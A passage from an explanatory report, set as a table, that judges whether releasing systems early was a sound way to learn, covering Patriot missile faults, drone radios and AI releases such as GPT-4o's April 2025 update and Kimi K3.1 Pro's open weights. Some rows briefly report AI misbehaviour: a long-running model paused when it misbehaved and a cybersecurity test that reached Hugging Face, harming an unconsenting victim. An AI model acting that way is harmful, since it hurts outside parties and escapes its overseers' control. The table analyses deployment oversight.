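A single condition can make a release fail, so the table lists the condition that mattered most in each case. Its assessments of developers are based on what they knew at the time or could easily have found out.

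| Case | Sound way to learn? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence, 2004 | As a test bed, yes; as a working defence, no | Engineers needed real parts in place to test the system, but leaders could not safely rely on it when cheaper tests were still outstanding |
| Patriot clock error, 1991 | No | A long test run would have exposed the fault, and the correction took ten days to arrive |
| Patriot identification faults, 2003 | No | Exercises had already revealed the problem with Mode IV, but nobody with authority had fixed it |
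| Ukrainian drone radios | Mostly | A lost drone is replaceable, pilots notice at once, and waiting for a perfect radio also costs lives |
| New models within 30 days, for office work | Yes, if someone records errors | Public use resembles the task, and people can usually correct a bad document |
| New models within 30 days, for targeting | No | Public use doesn't test the task, and nobody can reverse a mistaken strike |
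| GPT-3's private trial | Mostly | OpenAI could watch a limited group and cut off customers, though it was slow to deal with some misuse |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | OpenAI had warnings from its own testers and still gave the update to everyone within about a day |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Mostly | A small group used it under monitoring, and OpenAI paused access when it misbehaved |
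| Cybersecurity test that reached Hugging Face | No | OpenAI had not secured the test environment, and the victim had never agreed to take part |
| Claude Mythos Preview for selected partners | Mostly, for learning what it can do | Anthropic could withdraw access, but partners' good behaviour says little about criminals |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's published weights | No | Moonshot cannot correct or recall the copies, so its tests before release had to be enough |
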